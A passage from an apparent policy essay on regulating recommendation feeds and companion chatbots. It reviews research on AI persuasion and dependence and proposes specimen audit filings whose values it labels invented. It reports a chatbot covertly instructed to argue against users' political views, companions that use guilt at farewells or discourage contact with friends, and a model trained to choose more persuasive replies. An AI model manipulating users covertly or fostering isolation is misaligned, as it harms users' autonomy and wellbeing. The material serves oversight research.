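A change of opinion is also a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a persuasive chat raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that shifted attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing minds and the worst at getting people to sign.

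In all three studies, researchers paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation of a kind few users would seek out. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 Americans received a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Those views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation.

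The gap makes more sense once reach and strength are separate:

average effect on all users = share of users reached × effect on each person reached

The covert instruction raised the share of people who encountered an argument by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on each of them was 0.068, so the average effect was about 0.035. The chatbot brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it. Even the users it reached changed their views far less than people did after the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

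Velez and colleagues conclude that tests should measure both how often persuasion reaches people and how well it works when it does. They also suggest that outsiders send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Their result may not carry over to companion chatbots, because they tested one low-profile issue on people who had used the chatbot for a month, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. A character that someone has confided in for two years might be more persuasive.

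### Whether a companion builds dependence

A dependence test needs a comparison, because almost anything people do daily for three weeks can become a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a 21-day trial with the same design and 183 participants, apparently the same one. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against assuming that companions are always addictive. But the participants were volunteers assigned to chat, not lonely people who had sought out a companion.

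Studies of people who chose a companion lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 completed the second survey about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Long-term use predicted lower well-being, partly because people had less contact with other humans. The researchers adjusted for drop-outs, but they could not randomly assign people to a year of companionship, so unhappiness may have led to the use rather than the reverse.

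Conversations also contain evidence of emotional dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) identifies signs such as turning to the companion more and more for reassurance. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Software could count such remarks, but it would have to read users' most private messages, and this participant might be worse off without the companion.

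### What the industry standard asks companies to measure

In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a voluntary standard, the *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (T/ISC 0091-2025). It includes none of these measurements and sets no threshold for addiction, manipulation, viewing time or spending. The only deadline is two working days, for updating a company's public notice after a major change to an algorithm.

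The standard distinguishes between 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should"). Companies shall not lead users into addiction by recommending highly repetitive content. They should mix up similar items and should consider reminders at night. Autoplay does not come up. The standard suggests three measures of a recommendation algorithm's performance:

- how much of the available content it covers
- how well its recommendations match users' interests
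- how satisfied users are

The second measure could reward a company for a change that made its users sleep less. Luo and colleagues think the sleep reminders kept people up partly because they helped the software match videos to users' tastes, which could also improve a company's accuracy score.

The standard does recommend that companies have a platform for controlled experiments and survey a sample of users after launching an algorithm. Both tools are useful, but the survey questions it lists concern unfair treatment and nuisance from notifications and pop-up ads. The standard also recommends outside assessment but doesn't require it. The drafters included Kuaishou and Alibaba, so large platforms at least accept that a company can run experiments on its own algorithms. A regulator would mainly need to add the right questions.

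### Two specimen filings

The self-assessment templates for feeds now have headings for risk mitigation, user rights, content and diversity. The examples below have fields for results instead. Every value in the last column is invented.

**Short-video feed**

| Question | Evidence required | Who could verify it | Invented example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do people watch, and when? | Daily minutes for the median user and the heaviest tenth, and the share of viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. | The regulator, from a sample of server logs | 48 minutes; over 260 minutes; 9% |
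| How far does viewing exceed people's plans? | A random sample states a plan on opening the app, and the company compares it with the logs | University researchers with their own panel | Planned 20 minutes, watched 34 (70% over) |
| What does autoplay add? | An eight-week test that withholds it from a random group | An auditor who draws the groups and holds the raw results | 11% more viewing |
| Do reminders reduce viewing? | A randomised test, with follow-up after the reminders stop | The same auditor | 1% less late-night viewing, which could be chance |
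| Does an unwanted topic stay away? | Test accounts reject a topic, then watch one video about it | Any university | 5% of the feed after rejection, 22% a week later |
| Does the opt-out work? | Share of users who try it, share of recruits who find it within two minutes, and share still opted out after 30 days | Researchers for the second figure, the regulator for the others | 0.8%; 38%; 55% |
| What has changed since the last filing? | Every update that raised viewing by more than 1% in the company's own tests | An auditor, from the test records | Three updates: 1.2%, 1.4% and 2% |

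**Companion chatbot**

| Question | Evidence required | Who could verify it | Invented example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do people use it? | Daily minutes for the median user and the heaviest tenth, adding up all sessions in a day | The regulator, from a sample of logs | 35 minutes; over 190 minutes |
| What happens at goodbye? | 1,000 scripted farewells across the most popular characters | Anyone with an account | 4% of replies use guilt or a teaser |
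| Does it turn users against other people? | Testers play a lonely user over 20 sessions, and independent raters judge the replies | A testing laboratory | In 3 of 50 trials, it discouraged contact with a friend |
| Does it build dependence? | A randomised trial against another daily activity, with follow-up a month after payments end | A university that registers the trial in advance | 31% still use it daily, against 24% for word games; no change in time with friends |
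| Can it shift opinions and actions? | A randomised trial that measures both, with a check of factual accuracy | A testing laboratory | 6 points on opinions; 9 points on signing a petition; 12% of claims false |
| How often does it try? | Share of ordinary chats in which it argues for a political or commercial position unprompted | An auditor, from a sample of chats with users' consent | 0.4% |
| Does it sell to people in distress? | Share of spending within ten minutes of a message that expresses distress | The regulator, from payment records and automated labels | 7% |

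The last field for the feed would require a company to report giving more weight to viewing time if its own tests showed that the change made people watch more. The present filing can miss such a change. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and a company could split one large update into several small ones, so an auditor would also have to add up the updates over the year.

The third companion field would cover cases like the woman whose character turned her against her sister. It is the least reliable field because raters will disagree and testers pretending to be lonely may not write as lonely people do.

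### Objections to the specimens

**Companies will manipulate the measurements.** If the regulator judges a feed by the gap between how long people plan to watch and how long they do, the app could ask "Settling in for an hour?" to get them to plan longer sessions. A company might also recognise test accounts and show them a tamer feed. The best response is to take the choice of method away from the company. The regulator would set the wording of the question, an auditor would draw the sample, and researchers would repeat the measurement with people they recruited themselves. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to investigate. Keeping some tests secret, as the European Commission does, would also help.

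**Heavy use isn't always harmful**, so the specimens don't limit hours. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) quotes the view that repeated use becomes a problem when habits "consistently undercut users' goals". Someone who plans to watch for three hours and enjoys them has no gap between planned and actual viewing time. Plans are an imperfect guide to goals, since people can be glad they watched longer than they intended. Asking a sample of users the next morning whether they would have preferred to stop sooner would separate many of these cases from those people regret. The regulator should treat a large gap combined with regret as a warning, and investigate further if it finds only a large gap.

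**Trade secrets need not prevent disclosure.** A company could fairly refuse to publish its ranking weights, but the specimens don't require them. They do require some valuable information, such as how much viewing autoplay adds. Officials could receive the exact figure and publish a range, such as "10% to 15%". Results from test accounts and scripted goodbyes need no protection because they reveal only what any user could see.

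**Small firms can't afford it.** For the experiments, they often can't. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

If the standard deviation of viewing time equals the average, which is a guess, detecting a 5% change takes 6,400 people in each of two groups, and detecting a 1% change takes 160,000 in each. A group of 160,000 is less than 0.1% of Hongguo's daily users, but an app with 10,000 users couldn't detect even the 5% change. Small apps should skip those fields and do the goodbye, opt-out and test-account checks, which need a few people and a few days. The 2026 Companion Measures already use 100,000 monthly users as one trigger for an assessment, and the same cutoff could apply here. A small app can still harm its users, so the regulator would need the power to order a full test after serious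 complaints.

**A state could use the measurements to persuade more effectively.** This objection is harder to answer than the others because researchers have already shown how it would work. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. An agency that collected the same records to police chatbots could train a propaganda tool on them. The worry is plausible because the Chinese agencies that planned the oversight system wanted to spread "positive energy" more accurately and effectively.

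Knowing that 4% of farewells use guilt would help a propagandist very little, and viewing times not much more, but records of which arguments moved which people are dangerous. A country could have an independent laboratory run the persuasion trials, publish only the overall effects and the error rate, and delete the conversations. It could also require the same tests for official messages as for commercial ones. China has no body independent enough to keep such records from the Party, so the safer course there would be to leave the opinion trials out of the filing and keep the fields on viewing time, goodbyes and opt-outs. The CAC would then learn less about political persuasion.
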